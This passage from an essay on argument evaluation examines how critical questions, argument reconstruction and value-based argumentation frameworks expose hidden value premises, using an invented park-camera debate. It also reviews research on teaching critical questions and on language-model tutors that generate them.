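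This seems the right answer to Blair, but it means a list can show only that an argument has survived the usual objections, not that it is good. It also makes the lists less useful for finding hidden value premises. If nearly everyone in a community shares a value, arguments that rely on it will rarely fail there, so the value is unlikely to appear on a list of common failures.

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, examined the collection that Walton, Reed and Macagno published in 2008. Of its 104 schemes, counting variants, 49 have no critical questions. Lumer sorted the collection's questions, about 170 in total, by type. He found 64 about special circumstances that would undermine the argument, 52 about whether a premise is true, and only one about a missing premise. That one belongs to a scheme for rejecting a person's argument because their actions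 don't match it. An unstated value premise is a missing premise, so the standard collection has almost none of the questions that would reveal it most directly. Other questions can still reveal it indirectly, as the one about conflicting goals sometimes does.

In his main argument, Lumer goes further and claims that an argument's quality cannot depend on a conversation. An argument is equally good whether its listener accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. People also evaluate arguments by long-dead authors, who can't answer questions.

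Ian Dove replied to an earlier version of this objection that a reader can imagine the other side of the conversation, for instance by asking whether a defender of Plato could answer a question that Plato no longer can. Lumer responds with the example of a proposal by Plato that has a bad side effect nobody knew about at the time. Plato could not have answered an objection about the side effect, but the proposal is bad because of the side effect, not because he couldn't answer. According to Lumer, an unanswered request for a justification shows only that the argument is inadequate for a listener who cannot check the premise, not that the argument is invalid.

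Lumer is probably right about what makes an argument good, but a judge also needs rules about the burden of proof, because the judge has to decide at the end of a debate based on what the debaters have said. These rules are compatible with Lumer's account as long as the judge remembers that the verdict could be wrong. But the judge can't expect later discoveries to correct a mistake about a value premise as easily as they would correct a mistake about side effects.

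When critics charged that his schemes lacked a real theory, Walton replied that programmers had implemented them in Carneades. Lumer answers that the program would run a fallacious scheme just as well as a good one. The same limit applies to values, because Carneades can record that the council still has to answer the question about tidiness, but a person has to judge whether the answer is good.

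In *Schemes, Critical Questions, and Complete Argument Evaluation* (2020), Yu and Zenker hold that evaluating an argument completely means asking every critical question relevant to it, and that the field has no method for doing this. They start from a form general enough to cover all schemes (premises; if the premises, then the conclusion; so the conclusion) instead of adding to the lists for particular schemes. They propose a list of questions for this form and argue that the list is both complete and usable.

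A very general question may not help a listener notice a particular value premise. "Does the conclusion follow from the premises?" covers every unstated value premise, but a listener who hasn't noticed the value will probably say yes. Yu and Zenker intend their list to guide people who write more specific questions, and it could work well for that. For example, none of the value-based scheme's sixteen questions covers whether the gain is worth the losses in the step from "this promotes public safety" to "we should do it". Someone checking those questions against the general form would find the gap.

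### Adding the missing premises

Becker describes a rival method that doesn't depend on a list. The analyst adds premises to an argument until it is deductively valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. If the conclusion is uncertain, the analyst adds a word like "presumably". The critic then only has to check the premises. Becker thinks most critical questions are really unstated premises.

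The method works well on an argument from earlier: "Raising the minimum wage would cost some jobs, so Congress should leave it alone." A critic might ask how likely the losses are, what the evidence is and what else would happen. The debater could cite five studies and admit that most low-paid workers would earn more, without ever saying why the lost jobs matter more than the higher pay. But no number of studies will make the argument valid. For that, the analyst has to add something like one of these:

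- Congress should never do anything that costs jobs.
- Congress should not make the worst-off people worse off, and the people who lost their jobs would be among the worst-off.
- Congress should not do anything that does more harm than good, and the lost jobs would do more harm than the higher pay would do good.

Almost no one would accept the first premise, since it would stop Congress from closing a dangerous factory. The second is partly factual, because economists can investigate who would lose their jobs. The third requires comparing the jobs directly with the pay. A listener could accept any one of them and reject the others, and the debater may not have had any of them in mind.

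Becker admits an everyday argument may have indefinitely many reconstructions, each an interpretation the arguer can reject. Walton, Reed and Macagno called adding premises "perilous" for this reason. Lumer replies that they confuse finding out what the arguer thought with checking whether the argument works. If the arguer rejects the premise that would make the argument valid, the original argument was not a shortened version of that valid one.

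A little logic shows what the different reconstructions have in common. Let P be "raising the minimum wage would cost some jobs", C be "Congress should leave it alone" and X be whatever the analyst adds. Then:

> P and X together entail C exactly when X alone entails "if P, then C".

So every successful addition commits the debater at least to the premise that if raising the minimum wage would eliminate some jobs, Congress should leave it unchanged. The judge can hold the debater to that much without guessing at their thoughts. This is a value premise because it leads from a fact to what Congress should do. It doesn't explain why the jobs matter so much, so the judge should then ask the debater which stronger premise they accept. The judge avoids the straw man complaint by using the reconstruction only to locate the gap and letting the debater fill it.

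For arguments about what to do, Lumer recommends a standard form from decision theory. In simplified notation, for an action a with relevant consequences c₁ to cₙ:

> D(a) = d(a) + P(c₁ | a) × d(c₁) + … + P(cₙ | a) × d(cₙ)

Here D(a) is the expected desirability of the action, d is how desirable something is in itself for a particular person, and P is the probability of a consequence if the agent takes the action. Suppose the council is indifferent to armrests in themselves. It thinks they have a 90% chance of emptying the square, which it values at 10, and a 50% chance of driving people to the riverbank, which it values at −x. Then D(a) is 9 − x/2, so the benches are worth having only if x is less than 18.

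The numbers are artificial, but anyone completing the formula must state a value for each consequence. The formula also makes clear that a consequence is always desirable or undesirable for somebody. A councillor and a rough sleeper would enter different numbers, and the formula does not specify whose numbers count.

When a conclusion is uncertain, Becker adds the premise that it is reliable enough to act on, which is another value premise that is easy to overlook. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's standard example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. Becker remarks that this conclusion would be reliable enough for choosing a topic of small talk but not for issuing a passport. Dr Shah's threshold for calling the playground "safe" is a premise of the same kind, and none of the six questions about experts mentions it.

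Reconstructing an argument helps much less when its wording already contains the value judgment. "Rough sleepers have blighted the square, and the council ought to remove any blight, so it ought to remove them" has no obvious missing premise, and checking the first premise only means looking at the photographs again. Describing the square differently would help more.

The method is also slow. Becker regards it as something to do after an argument and recommends memorized critical questions during one. He suggests checking whether a list of questions is complete by comparing it with several reconstructions. The slowness matters less for someone judging a written debate between AI systems, who has more time than a person in a live argument.

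### The wrong scheme brings the wrong questions

Each scheme has its own critical questions, so a critic has to identify the scheme before using them. The argument about the minimum wage has a causal premise, and a hurried reader might take it for an argument from cause to effect. One question for causal arguments, which Pyon and Ri quote, is whether other factors could interfere with the effect. The debate would then turn to whether rising demand might save the jobs, and both sides could argue about this well without anyone asking whether the jobs matter more than the pay.

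Pinto argued that people can recognize a scheme only after they have worked out what the arguer left unstated, so the scheme can't help them find it. Godden and Walton partly agree. They describe the choice of a scheme as a hypothesis based on the stated premises, words like "so" and "because", and the context. Once the analyst has a hypothesis, the scheme shows what else the argument ought to contain. If the arguer would reject one of those parts, perhaps they were using a different scheme, or using this one badly.

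This answers Pinto when the missing part is something the analyst would recognize. It works less well for values, because a reader who shares the hidden value will see no need for a scheme with a place for it. The causal reading of the minimum-wage argument seems complete to someone who already thinks jobs come first.

Starting from the conclusion avoids some of these mistakes. Pyon and Ri point out that each scheme supports only certain kinds of conclusion. An argument from correlation can establish a cause, while practical reasoning can establish whether an action is desirable. "Congress should leave it alone" is a conclusion about what to do, so an argument from cause to effect can supply at most one step towards it.

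An argument may still fit several schemes. The councillor's argument for opening the playground is both an appeal to an expert and an argument for an action, so a critic who has time should ask both sets of questions.

Schemes also differ in how general they are. In another of Blair's examples, June tells him to take ibuprofen for his knee because his doctor prescribed it. Her argument fits both a narrow scheme about doctors and treatments and a general one about authorities and solutions to problems. Blair leaves open which level is right. A narrow scheme can have more specific questions, such as whether the patient is willing to accept the side effects, but covering every subject would take a huge number of narrow schemes. Lumer complains that the existing list of 104 schemes is already laborious to use and hard to memorize, and he guesses that it contains only about a thousandth of all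 possible schemes. Macagno and Walton make a similar complaint about the sixteen questions for a single scheme.

Adding the missing premises is useful here because the reader doesn't have to identify the right scheme first. "It would cost some jobs" does not entail "Congress should leave it alone", whether the reader classifies the minimum wage argument under causes, consequences or practical reasoning. In each case, the reader still has to say what would connect the two statements.

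## One argument examined question by question

To find out what connects an argument's premises to its conclusion, a judge has to choose questions from several lists and put them in some order. Here is an invented case, with invented figures. A city wants to reduce violence in its parks, and a debater argues:

> The city should put cameras in every park. There were 120 assaults last year, cameras cut such offences by a quarter in comparable cities, and criminologists agree this is necessary to make the parks safe.

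Apart from "should", most of this sounds like a summary of research.

### Taking the argument apart

The debater states four things:

- Circumstantial premise: there were 120 assaults last year.
- Means-goal premise: cameras would cut assaults by a quarter, as they did in comparable cities.
- Expert opinion: criminologists agree that cameras are necessary to make the parks safe.
- Claim for action: the city should put cameras in every park.

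The argument's main scheme is practical reasoning. The argument also contains an appeal to experts and an argument from classification, since "safe" puts the parks in a category. The debater hasn't stated the goal and the value as separate premises, so "to make the parks safe" has to serve as both. The debater also hasn't said where the 120 assaults took place. Suppose the judge checks and finds that all of them were in the parks.

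Cutting 120 assaults a year by a quarter would leave about 90. If cameras would make the parks safe, then 90 assaults a year must count as safe and 120 must not. The debater hasn't explained why the threshold for safety lies between those numbers.

Calling the cameras necessary also doesn't show that the city should use them. Macagno and Walton distinguish between arguments based on a necessary means and those based on a sufficient one. If a means is only sufficient, the agent can look for another, but if it is necessary, the agent still has to decide whether using it is better than going without the goal. So even if the criminologists are right, the city could decide that the cameras would be worse than the assaults they prevent.

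### Seven questions in order

The questions below all come from the lists and methods in earlier sections. The judge asks about "safe" first, because nobody can check whether cameras are necessary for safety until the debater says what "safe" means. The judge asks about ranking last, after learning what each side of the comparison contains.

| | Question | Answer in the debate | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
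| 1 | What does "safe" mean here? | Fewer than 100 assaults a year in all the parks together. | Value |
| 2 | What did the experts assert, and is it in their field? | Eight criminologists out of ten agreed in a survey that "cameras are necessary to make the parks safe". | Mixture |
| 3 | Would another description of the circumstances support a different action? | 90 of the 120 assaults happened in three of the city's 40 parks. | Fact |
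| 4 | Would the action have these consequences? | Assaults fell by a quarter in four cities of similar size. | Fact |
| 5 | Could something else achieve the same goal? | Patrols would prevent as many assaults, but they are too expensive. | Mixture |
| 6 | Would a side effect set another value back? | The cameras would record every visitor, but the city would delete the footage after 30 days, so privacy is safe. | Mixture |
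| 7 | Which value matters more? | Safety. | Value |

The answer about "safe" contains a number but is still a value judgment, because people who accept the same police records could draw the line at 20 assaults or at 200. But the number is useful because it makes several of the other answers easier to check.

The criminologists in the survey agreed to a sentence with an undefined word in it, and they may have had different numbers in mind. With the debater's number, the sentence becomes "only cameras would bring assaults below 100", a claim criminologists are qualified to judge. But the debater then admits that patrols would work as well. So cameras are "necessary" only if patrols cost too much, and criminologists have no special authority on how much the city should spend.

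The number also weakens the case for putting cameras in every park. If cameras cut assaults by a quarter wherever the city installs them, putting them in the three worst parks would prevent 22 or 23 assaults a year. That would leave about 97, which already meets the debater's definition of safe. Cameras in the other 37 parks would prevent only seven or eight more. The debater could settle for three parks or reply that people who use quiet parks deserve the same protection as everyone else. That reply would add a value premise about fairness that would have been hard to guess from the original argument.

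The answer about the four cities is factual but incomplete. Having similar populations doesn't make them comparable to this city if, for example, their staff watched the screens live and this city plans only to record.

What the cameras would record is also a factual question, but whether deleting the footage protects privacy depends on what privacy means. Deletion protects privacy if it means that nobody can look up where someone was last spring, but makes no difference if it means being able to walk in a park without a camera pointing at you.

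The answer to the last question is too short to be much use. Christian Kock, whom Macagno and Walton cite, argues that people can compare values in a particular case even if they can't rank them in the abstract. The judge should therefore ask whether preventing about 30 assaults a year matters more than leaving every visitor unrecorded.

The full argument for cameras in every park turns out to need these value premises:

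- Fewer than 100 assaults a year is safe enough.
- Avoiding the cost of patrols is worth the disadvantages of cameras.
- Quiet parks should have the same protection as dangerous ones.
- Preventing about 30 assaults a year matters more than the privacy of everyone the cameras would record.

None of these is absurd, and a judge might accept all four. The original argument asked the judge to accept them without seeing them.

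### Reversing the ranking

The last premise ranks one value above another, and a judge can test how much depends on it by reversing the ranking. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) provides a formal way to do this.

He starts from a model by Phan Minh Dung, in which a dispute consists only of arguments and the attacks between them. A group of arguments is a defensible position if its members don't attack each other and the group counterattacks every argument that attacks one of them. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else is involved, either one is a defensible position by itself, and the model gives no reason to choose between them.

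In Bench-Capon's example, one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides agree that the policies would have these effects, and both value equality and enterprise. They disagree about taxes because they rank the two values differently.

A value-based argumentation framework therefore adds a set of values, a rule that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking. An attack no longer succeeds automatically:

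> X defeats Y for an audience exactly when X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's.

Let A be the argument that the city should install the cameras, for the sake of safety. Let B be the argument that it should not, for the sake of privacy. A and B attack each other. If an audience ranks safety above privacy, B's attack fails and A's succeeds, so A wins. If it ranks privacy higher, B wins. If it has no ranking, both attacks succeed and, as in Dung's model, neither argument wins.

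Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. "Objectively" means only that the argument is accepted under every ranking, given these arguments and attacks, so an objectively acceptable argument can still be false.

A judge can do the same without software by deciding the debate once, then deciding it again as someone with the opposite ranking of the values would. If the winner changes, the verdict depends on the ranking. The judge can then say so, or return the question to the people the decision affects. This takes longer with more values, since three values have six possible rankings and four have twenty-four. But Bench-Capon expects few values in practice and thinks two are enough to model many disputes.

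Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, apply the method to a debate about road deaths in the UK. The government can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Cameras and education would both save lives, but cameras intrude on privacy and education strains the budget. If motorists would slow down and this would reduce deaths, the result depends on the ranking:

- Budget, then life, then privacy: install cameras.
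- Budget, then privacy, then life: do nothing.
- Privacy, then life, then budget: educate motorists.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon recommend education for a slightly different ranking, with privacy first, then budget, then life. This looks like a slip, because if budget outranks life, the objection about cost defeats the argument for education, as it does in their other examples.

Ranking whole values is also crude. Suppose someone proposes cameras in the park toilets. This again sets safety against privacy, so an audience that chose cameras for the paths would have to choose them for the toilets too. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, state the general condition that, for a given audience, all attacks from arguments with one value on arguments with another must have the same outcome.

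Sadowski and Chudziak study attacks that succeed only in some circumstances. For example, a safety argument might defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. They tested how often value rankings could reproduce such patterns, allowing a separate ranking for each set of circumstances. Among randomly generated disputes with two sets of circumstances, rankings could reproduce 10.5% of those with three arguments and about 0.003% of those with five. These figures may not apply to real disputes, which, as Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge, aren't random. The toilets are still a problem, but a judge can deal with them by treating privacy in a toilet and privacy on a path as two separate values.

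### Adding a fact

An opponent adds argument C: the other cities are not comparable, because their staff watched the screens live. C attacks A but does not appeal to safety or privacy.

Bench-Capon handles such arguments by treating fact as a special value that every audience ranks highest. He reasons that people may choose between values such as life and property, but that denying facts is "wishful thinking". C therefore defeats A for every audience. B is then acceptable even to people who put safety first, because A was its only attacker. This shows only that the debater's evidence from other cities doesn't support cameras, not that cameras would fail.

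The debater could reply that the cities are comparable after all, because most of the screens there were unattended. Two factual arguments now attack each other, and no ranking can separate them. The winner depends on both the facts and the audience:

| | The cities are comparable | The cities are not comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Safety ranks higher | A wins | B wins |
| Privacy ranks higher | B wins | B wins |

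A judge who puts privacy first can ignore the dispute about the cities, while one who puts safety first has to settle it. Bench-Capon recommends resolving factual disputes before trying to persuade anyone with arguments about values.

An argument about values can also be acceptable to every audience without support from facts. Bench-Capon borrows an example in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. The first argument is that Hal was justified because his life was at stake. The second attacks the first on the grounds that he violated Carla's property rights. The third attacks the second on the grounds that he did not violate them if he compensates her.

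People who put life first accept that Hal was justified, because the objection about property is too weak to defeat that conclusion. People who put property first also accept it, because compensation addresses the objection's concern about property.

The debater in the park case could try the same approach by proposing cameras that record only after someone presses an alarm button. If this protects visitors' privacy, it defeats B for an audience that puts privacy first, so A wins with both audiences. The debater has to take privacy seriously to win this way.

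### What a wrong label gains

The debater can get the same result with much less effort. Suppose the debater says, "Cameras are necessary for safe parks. That is simply what the research shows," and the judge labels A as a fact. Every audience ranks fact above privacy, so for every audience B's attack on A fails and A's attack on B succeeds. When the judge reverses the ranking of safety and privacy, A still wins, and the judge may conclude that A would convince people with any values, even though it wins only because it was labeled a fact.

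C can still defeat A, because one factual argument can defeat another. The opponent can therefore win by attacking the evidence but not by appealing to privacy. An opponent who wants to win will probably talk about the other cities, and the debate may end without anyone discussing whether the city should record people in parks.

Opponents of the cameras can use the same trick. If they say cameras "violate visitors' rights" and the judge labels this a fact too, A and B become two factual arguments that attack each other. The judge will then look for evidence to decide between them, although no evidence could show whether 30 assaults matter more than privacy.

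The most obvious mistake is to label an argument as a fact when its conclusion is about what someone should do. Under a rule against this, "the city should install cameras" would always need a value. But the debater could argue separately that "the parks cannot be safe without cameras," which sounds factual. Each argument has only one label, so the judge first has to split this one into an estimate of how many assaults would remain and a judgment about how many are acceptable.

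### Who chooses the labels?

Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute agree about which arguments to consider and which arguments attack which others. He also assumes that everyone accepts the values as worth promoting, so his model cannot test whether a value is legitimate. Whoever sets up the model also has to provide the labels before anyone can compare rankings.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016), in *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, acknowledge a similar problem with an earlier model of theirs. Much of the information in it was questionable, yet "beyond dispute during the practical reasoning itself". They distinguish several kinds of knowledge used in a decision. The present state of the world is objective, though people can be wrong about it. Whether equality of outcome or equality of opportunity promotes fairness is open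 to debate, and whether equality matters more than enterprise is, in their view, a matter of pure choice.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed linked schemes as a remedy. An opponent of the cameras could use them to dispute whether 90 assaults a year promotes safety at all, but somebody still has to notice that this is disputable.

In the road-deaths example, a value judgement is listed as a fact. The facts about the current situation include "there are more road deaths than there should be". This has the same status as "many motorists break the speed limits", although a count of deaths cannot show how many there should be. Reversing the order of life, privacy and budget doesn't change that statement. Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow a critic to reply that the number of deaths is acceptable, but only in answer to the question about whether the circumstances are as described, which a judge would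 expect to settle with statistics.

They also describe PARMENIDES, an online tool that presents a government policy to members of the public and lets them challenge it using critical questions. The tool helps show whether people reject a policy because of its facts, its likely effects or its values. But it leaves out the questions about the components of the model, so users depend on the designers to have separated facts from values correctly.

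Researchers have also begun to label the values in AI debates. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares appeals to values in AI-generated and human debates. But counting recognizable appeals would probably miss a value worded as a fact.

A judge can at least find out which labels matter by changing one and deciding the debate again. Suppose the judge has labelled both A and C as facts in the version with only A, B and C. C defeats A, so the label on A makes no difference yet. If the debater then refutes C, the label on A affects the result. A wins with every audience if it is labelled as a fact, but loses with people who put privacy first if it is labelled with the value of safety.

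The judge should therefore recheck that label. People who accept every measurement could still disagree about installing the cameras, so A needs a value premise. If nobody has written that premise down, changing labels won't supply it.

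## Do critical questions help people judge arguments?

The judge in the park case asked seven useful questions in a sensible order and knew how to interpret the answers. Most people who judge arguments, such as jurors and voters, have never heard of critical questions. Education researchers have taught critical questions to school and university students, but they have mostly measured what the students then wrote or said, and much less often how well they judged someone else's argument.

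### What people do without training

In *Douglas Walton's Contributions in Education*, Rapanta (2022) reviews research on schemes and critical questions in schools and universities. In one study, from 2009, middle-grade students wrote essays on whether teachers should give more homework. Most of them argued from consequences, which suits a question of policy, but they largely failed to address the critical questions for that scheme. A student might argue that more homework would raise grades without explaining why grades matter more than free evenings.

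People who leave such gaps in their own essays may still notice them in other people's. In interviews that Peter Jan Schellens and colleagues published in 2017, laypeople explained why they found some arguments stronger than others. They mentioned whether an authority had the right expertise and whether a consequence was likely and desirable. Desirability is a matter of values, and nobody had taught them to consider it. But it is easier to ask whether a stated consequence is desirable than to notice the value judgment in a word like "safe".

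In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults to classify short statements as factual claims, whether accurate or not, or as opinions. Only 26% correctly classified all five factual claims, and 35% correctly classified all five opinions. Someone guessing at random would get all five of either kind right about 3% of the time, so respondents did better than chance.

One of the opinions was that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour is essential for the health of the economy, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to mistake it for a fact. Matthew Mettler and Jeffery Mondak later found that as people's feelings about the parties became more polarized, they increasingly saw their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions.

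A judge with a list of critical questions still has to decide which statements to question. If Mettler and Mondak are right, a partisan judge will question the other side's values and treat their own as facts. Judging a debate is also harder than answering the surveys, because respondents saw one statement at a time and knew that some were opinions. A judge may have to notice a value premise that nobody has stated.

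### Better essays

In 2013, Yi Song and Ralph Ferretti taught one group of college students to revise their essays by asking and answering critical questions. A second group learned about argumentation schemes without the questions, and a third received neither kind of teaching. The students taught to use the questions wrote better essays than both other groups, with more counterarguments and rebuttals. Since the second group had also learned about schemes, the questions themselves probably caused the improvement. But Song and Ferretti assessed the students' own essays, so they didn't test whether the students became better at finding a hidden value premise in someone else's argument.

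Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues (2018), in *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments*, came a little closer to values. They worked with three sections of a university seminar that discussed social issues such as drug legalization. Before and during the discussions, students filled in a V-shaped worksheet, with one side's arguments on each arm and a conclusion at the bottom. In two of the three sections, the worksheet also had a box of critical questions for arguments from consequences.

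Over time, the students with the box wrote more refutations related to the questions. They also did this in an in-class essay without prompts, so they had learned something they could use from memory. The effect did not carry over to a course paper on whistleblowing.

In those papers, however, the students who had used the questions explicitly mentioned moral principles more often. For anyone looking for hidden value premises, this is the most encouraging result in the research on teaching critical questions. For example, a student might write that an employee should report a dangerous product because safety matters more than loyalty. A reader can then dispute that ranking, which would be missing if the student had written only that the product is dangerous.

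Nussbaum and colleagues think that weighing the arguments on each side was becoming an automatic habit for the students. This is plausible, because it is hard to weigh safety against loyalty without naming both. But there was only one comparison class, so something else about that class may explain the difference. The students were also stating principles in their own papers, and they might not have noticed a missing principle in someone else's, particularly if they agreed with it.

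### Seventh-graders and the gasoline tax

Nussbaum also led weekly discussions in a seventh-grade class, for a study he published with Ordene Edwards in 2011. *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions* (Nussbaum, Dove and Putney, 2023) includes part of one discussion, about whether to raise gasoline taxes to address global warming. The students first read a magazine article, filled in the V-shaped worksheet and answered five critical questions. Ten of them then took part in the discussion.

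One question was whether any of the reasons on one side were more important than those on the other. A boy had written that global warming was more important than cars. A girl said it was more important than holiday presents, presumably because families who spent more on fuel would have less for gifts. Nussbaum told her this was a good use of the question.

The question led both students to state a ranking, but neither had to defend it, and it is easy to rank global warming above holiday presents. A family that needs a car to get to work has more to lose from the tax, and weighing global warming against that family's income would have been harder.

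The class then voted, with four students for the tax and three against. Nussbaum asked one opponent why, and she replied that people could make cars that run on water. The others objected that this would waste water, and Nussbaum asked whether such cars were practical and how much they would cost. These are reasonable critical questions, but they turned the discussion to engineering. In the published transcript, no opponent explains what was wrong with the tax itself.

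The students could also suggest their own critical questions, one of which was "Who will pay for it?" This seems more useful here than a general question about side effects, because anyone answering it has to name the people who would lose money. The natural next question is why those people should pay.

According to Rapanta, the checklist led some students in the same study to write essays that weighed the two sides, refuted one or combined them. Others only repeated or amplified the side they already thought was stronger. A judge could likewise go through every question on a list without reconsidering anything.

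The person asking the questions in this class had also designed the worksheet, and less experienced people may find the questions harder to use. In *Extending Science Instruction beyond the CER*, Nussbaum, Van Winkle and colleagues (2024) worked with six middle-school science teachers, and only four were confident and skilled enough to include critical questions in their lessons. Surveys at the beginning and end of the school year suggested that the students had become more confident about criticizing arguments. This isn't evidence that they had become better at it, since a student could gain the same confidence by learning to object to everything.

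In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Their Evidence is No Good*, Nussbaum, Van Winkle and colleagues (2021) report that critical questions supported more complex discussions among middle-school students with low language scores. The complaint in the title is about evidence, as one would expect in a science class, and students who can make that complaint may still not object when good evidence supports a conclusion only with the help of a value premise.

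### Are good arguers good judges?

Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn (2009), in *What Constitutes Skilled Argumentation and How Does it Develop?*, tested whether people who learn to write better arguments also judge them better. Students at a city middle school in a low- to middle-income neighbourhood took a philosophy class twice a week, in which they debated social issues with one opponent after another and then as a whole class. The class did not teach critical questions. After a year, the students had become significantly better at responding directly to an opponent's argument.

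To test students' judgment, the researchers had them argue on a computer with an imaginary friend called Lee about topics such as why some students fail in school. Nine times, students had to choose the stronger of two replies. Both were true and about equally long, but one addressed Lee's argument and the other gave a separate reason for disagreeing. Students scored a point each time they chose the reply that addressed Lee's argument, so guessing would score 4.5 on average.

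| Group | People | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth-graders before the course | 92 | 5.66 |
| Seventh-graders after one year of it | 63 | 6.17 |
| Doctoral students in psychology | 37 | 7.46 |

The difference between the two groups of children was not statistically significant, and the seventh-graders were a year older. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that judging is harder than arguing because it requires people to think about the arguments themselves. The studies of essays can't replace a test of how well people judge arguments.

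Their way of scoring replies also has a drawback for anyone interested in values. Their example of the weaker kind of reply comes from a boy discussing whether a school should expel a student for misbehaving. When his opponent says the student deserves another chance, the boy answers that the student has been acting up for a while and that this isn't fair to the other children, who are trying to learn.

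Goldstein and colleagues call this reply weaker because it leaves the opponent's point about another chance intact. But it brings in a value the opponent had left out, so a judge who hears it knows that the decision involves weighing leniency towards one student against fairness to the rest. A stronger reply by their standard might be that the student has already had three chances, which would keep the debate on the student's record. A test of whether people can find hidden values would have to give credit for both kinds of reply.

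### A tutor that challenges assumptions

In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a tutor to question people about fallacies, which are persuasive but faulty patterns of reasoning. Each person defended a passage from a US presidential debate, and the tutor tried to get them to see what was wrong with it.

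The tutor looks in each reply for a claim, evidence for it and an assumption that connects the two. If the person asks what the problem is, the tutor explains it. Otherwise, it asks for evidence if there is none, then challenges the assumption if it is missing or unclear, and refutes the argument only when all three parts are present. In one example, a student thinks a candidate is unsuitable because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. The tutor asks for cases in which the friend's behaviour harmed the candidate's work.

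Challenging the assumption is the step most likely to expose a hidden value premise. But it comes after the request for evidence, so a person who keeps offering weak evidence might never reach it.

Twenty people debated with this tutor and with a plainer version that had only an instruction to act as an educator. They rated the full tutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the plainer one 3.35. The full tutor also did significantly better on seven of the other eight ratings, which included staying on the subject and asking for evidence. These ratings are opinions about the tutor. They don't measure whether anyone became better at spotting fallacies, or at the separate skill of spotting value premises.

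Shi and colleagues also ran a much larger test without people. GPT-4o simulated a student in 1,000 conversations with each version of the tutor, and another language model checked the tutor's behavior. The full tutor passed 84.5% of the checks on average, and the plainer one passed 31.2%. A third version, which had a list of mistakes to avoid, passed 61.5%.

These figures are also about the tutor. The simulated students were poor stand-ins for people because they kept defending the passage with tidy, repetitive arguments and rarely challenged the tutor. Human participants were less consistent but more inventive. Some gave counterexamples, some appealed to emotion, and some complained that the tutor's situations were too ideal.

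The tutor could also make people too suspicious. One check was whether it kept to its position throughout the conversation. That is good if the passage is fallacious, but leaving a value premise unstated isn't a fallacy. Helen left one out when she argued for turning back on the bear's trail, and her argument was fine. A tutor that never concedes would keep pressing her about it. She might learn to distrust any argument with an unstated premise, which would include nearly every argument she hears.

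### Time and false alarms

Critical questions take time. The seventh-graders discussed the gasoline tax over two weeks and still ran out of time while talking about alternative cars. Nussbaum and colleagues think it is unwieldy to teach students to recognize so many schemes. They propose nine general questions instead, based on Yu and Zenker's work on complete lists.

Three of the nine questions seem well suited to finding hidden values. The first is what the terms mean, which would have helped with "stability" in the argument about Assad. The second is whether any steps are missing, as they are between the lost jobs and leaving the minimum wage alone. The third is whether some reasons are more important than others, which worked on the seventh-graders. A person could remember these three without a worksheet. Nussbaum and colleagues illustrate the list with classroom examples but do not test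 it against longer lists.

False alarms are harder to see. Every argument for an action needs some value premise, so a judge who looks for one will always find one. The judge raises a false alarm by objecting to a premise that nobody could reasonably dispute or that makes no difference to the conclusion. The debater then has to spend a turn defending the premise, and the judge may come to doubt a sound argument.

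An experiment that counts only successes can hide this cost. Suppose that a judge reads 100 arguments and that 20 of them depend on a hidden value premise that someone could reasonably dispute. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Without the questions | With the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Disputable premises found, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| False alarms on the other 80 | 8 | 24 |
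| Total mistakes | 18 | 28 |
| Objections that were justified | 56% | 40% |

With the questions, the judge finds six more premises but raises sixteen more false alarms. That makes ten more mistakes in all, and most of the objections are now unjustified. The first row shows only the improvement, a rise in the judge's success rate from 50% to 80%. The questions are worth using only if missing a premise is at least 16/6, or about 2.7, times as bad as raising a false alarm. Dr Shah had to make the same kind of comparison before she could call the playground safe.

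A judge can make false alarms less harmful by asking about a suspicion instead of rejecting the argument because of it. If the debater gives a sensible answer in one sentence, the false alarm does little harm. This works less well if the judge questions only one side. A judge who mistakes their own party's opinions for facts will ask the other party's debater most of the questions, leaving that debater less time for everything else. Researchers should therefore count false alarms separately for arguments the judge agrees with and arguments the judge disagrees with.

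None of these studies tested people against an arguer who was trying to hide a value premise. Shi and colleagues did include simulated students who tried to disrupt the lesson, for example by changing the subject, and the tutor passed 60.7% of the checks on average. But those students weren't trying to hide a value from someone judging their argument.

A direct test would need debaters with a reason to hide the premise, such as payment for winning. It would also need some arguments with no disputable premise, so that researchers could count false alarms, and a comparison group that spent as long on ordinary questions, such as "Is this convincing?", because people may notice more by reading an argument twice. Rapanta, who found seventeen studies since 2011 that applied Walton's schemes in education, calls for more comparisons of this kind in classroom discussions.

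## Can language models ask the questions and find the value premises?

A language model can work through a long list of critical questions without tiring, which might solve the problem of time. It could help a judge by asking questions that challenge an argument, or by finding a premise the arguer left out and recognizing it as a value judgment. It could also judge the debate itself, using the questions to judge better. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a model may have one without the others. For example, a model that always asks for evidence may never question a word like "fairer".

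### A competition in asking questions

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams built systems to write critical questions. Each system read 34 passages from real debates and wrote three questions per passage. Of the winning system's 102 questions, 69 (67.6%) were useful.

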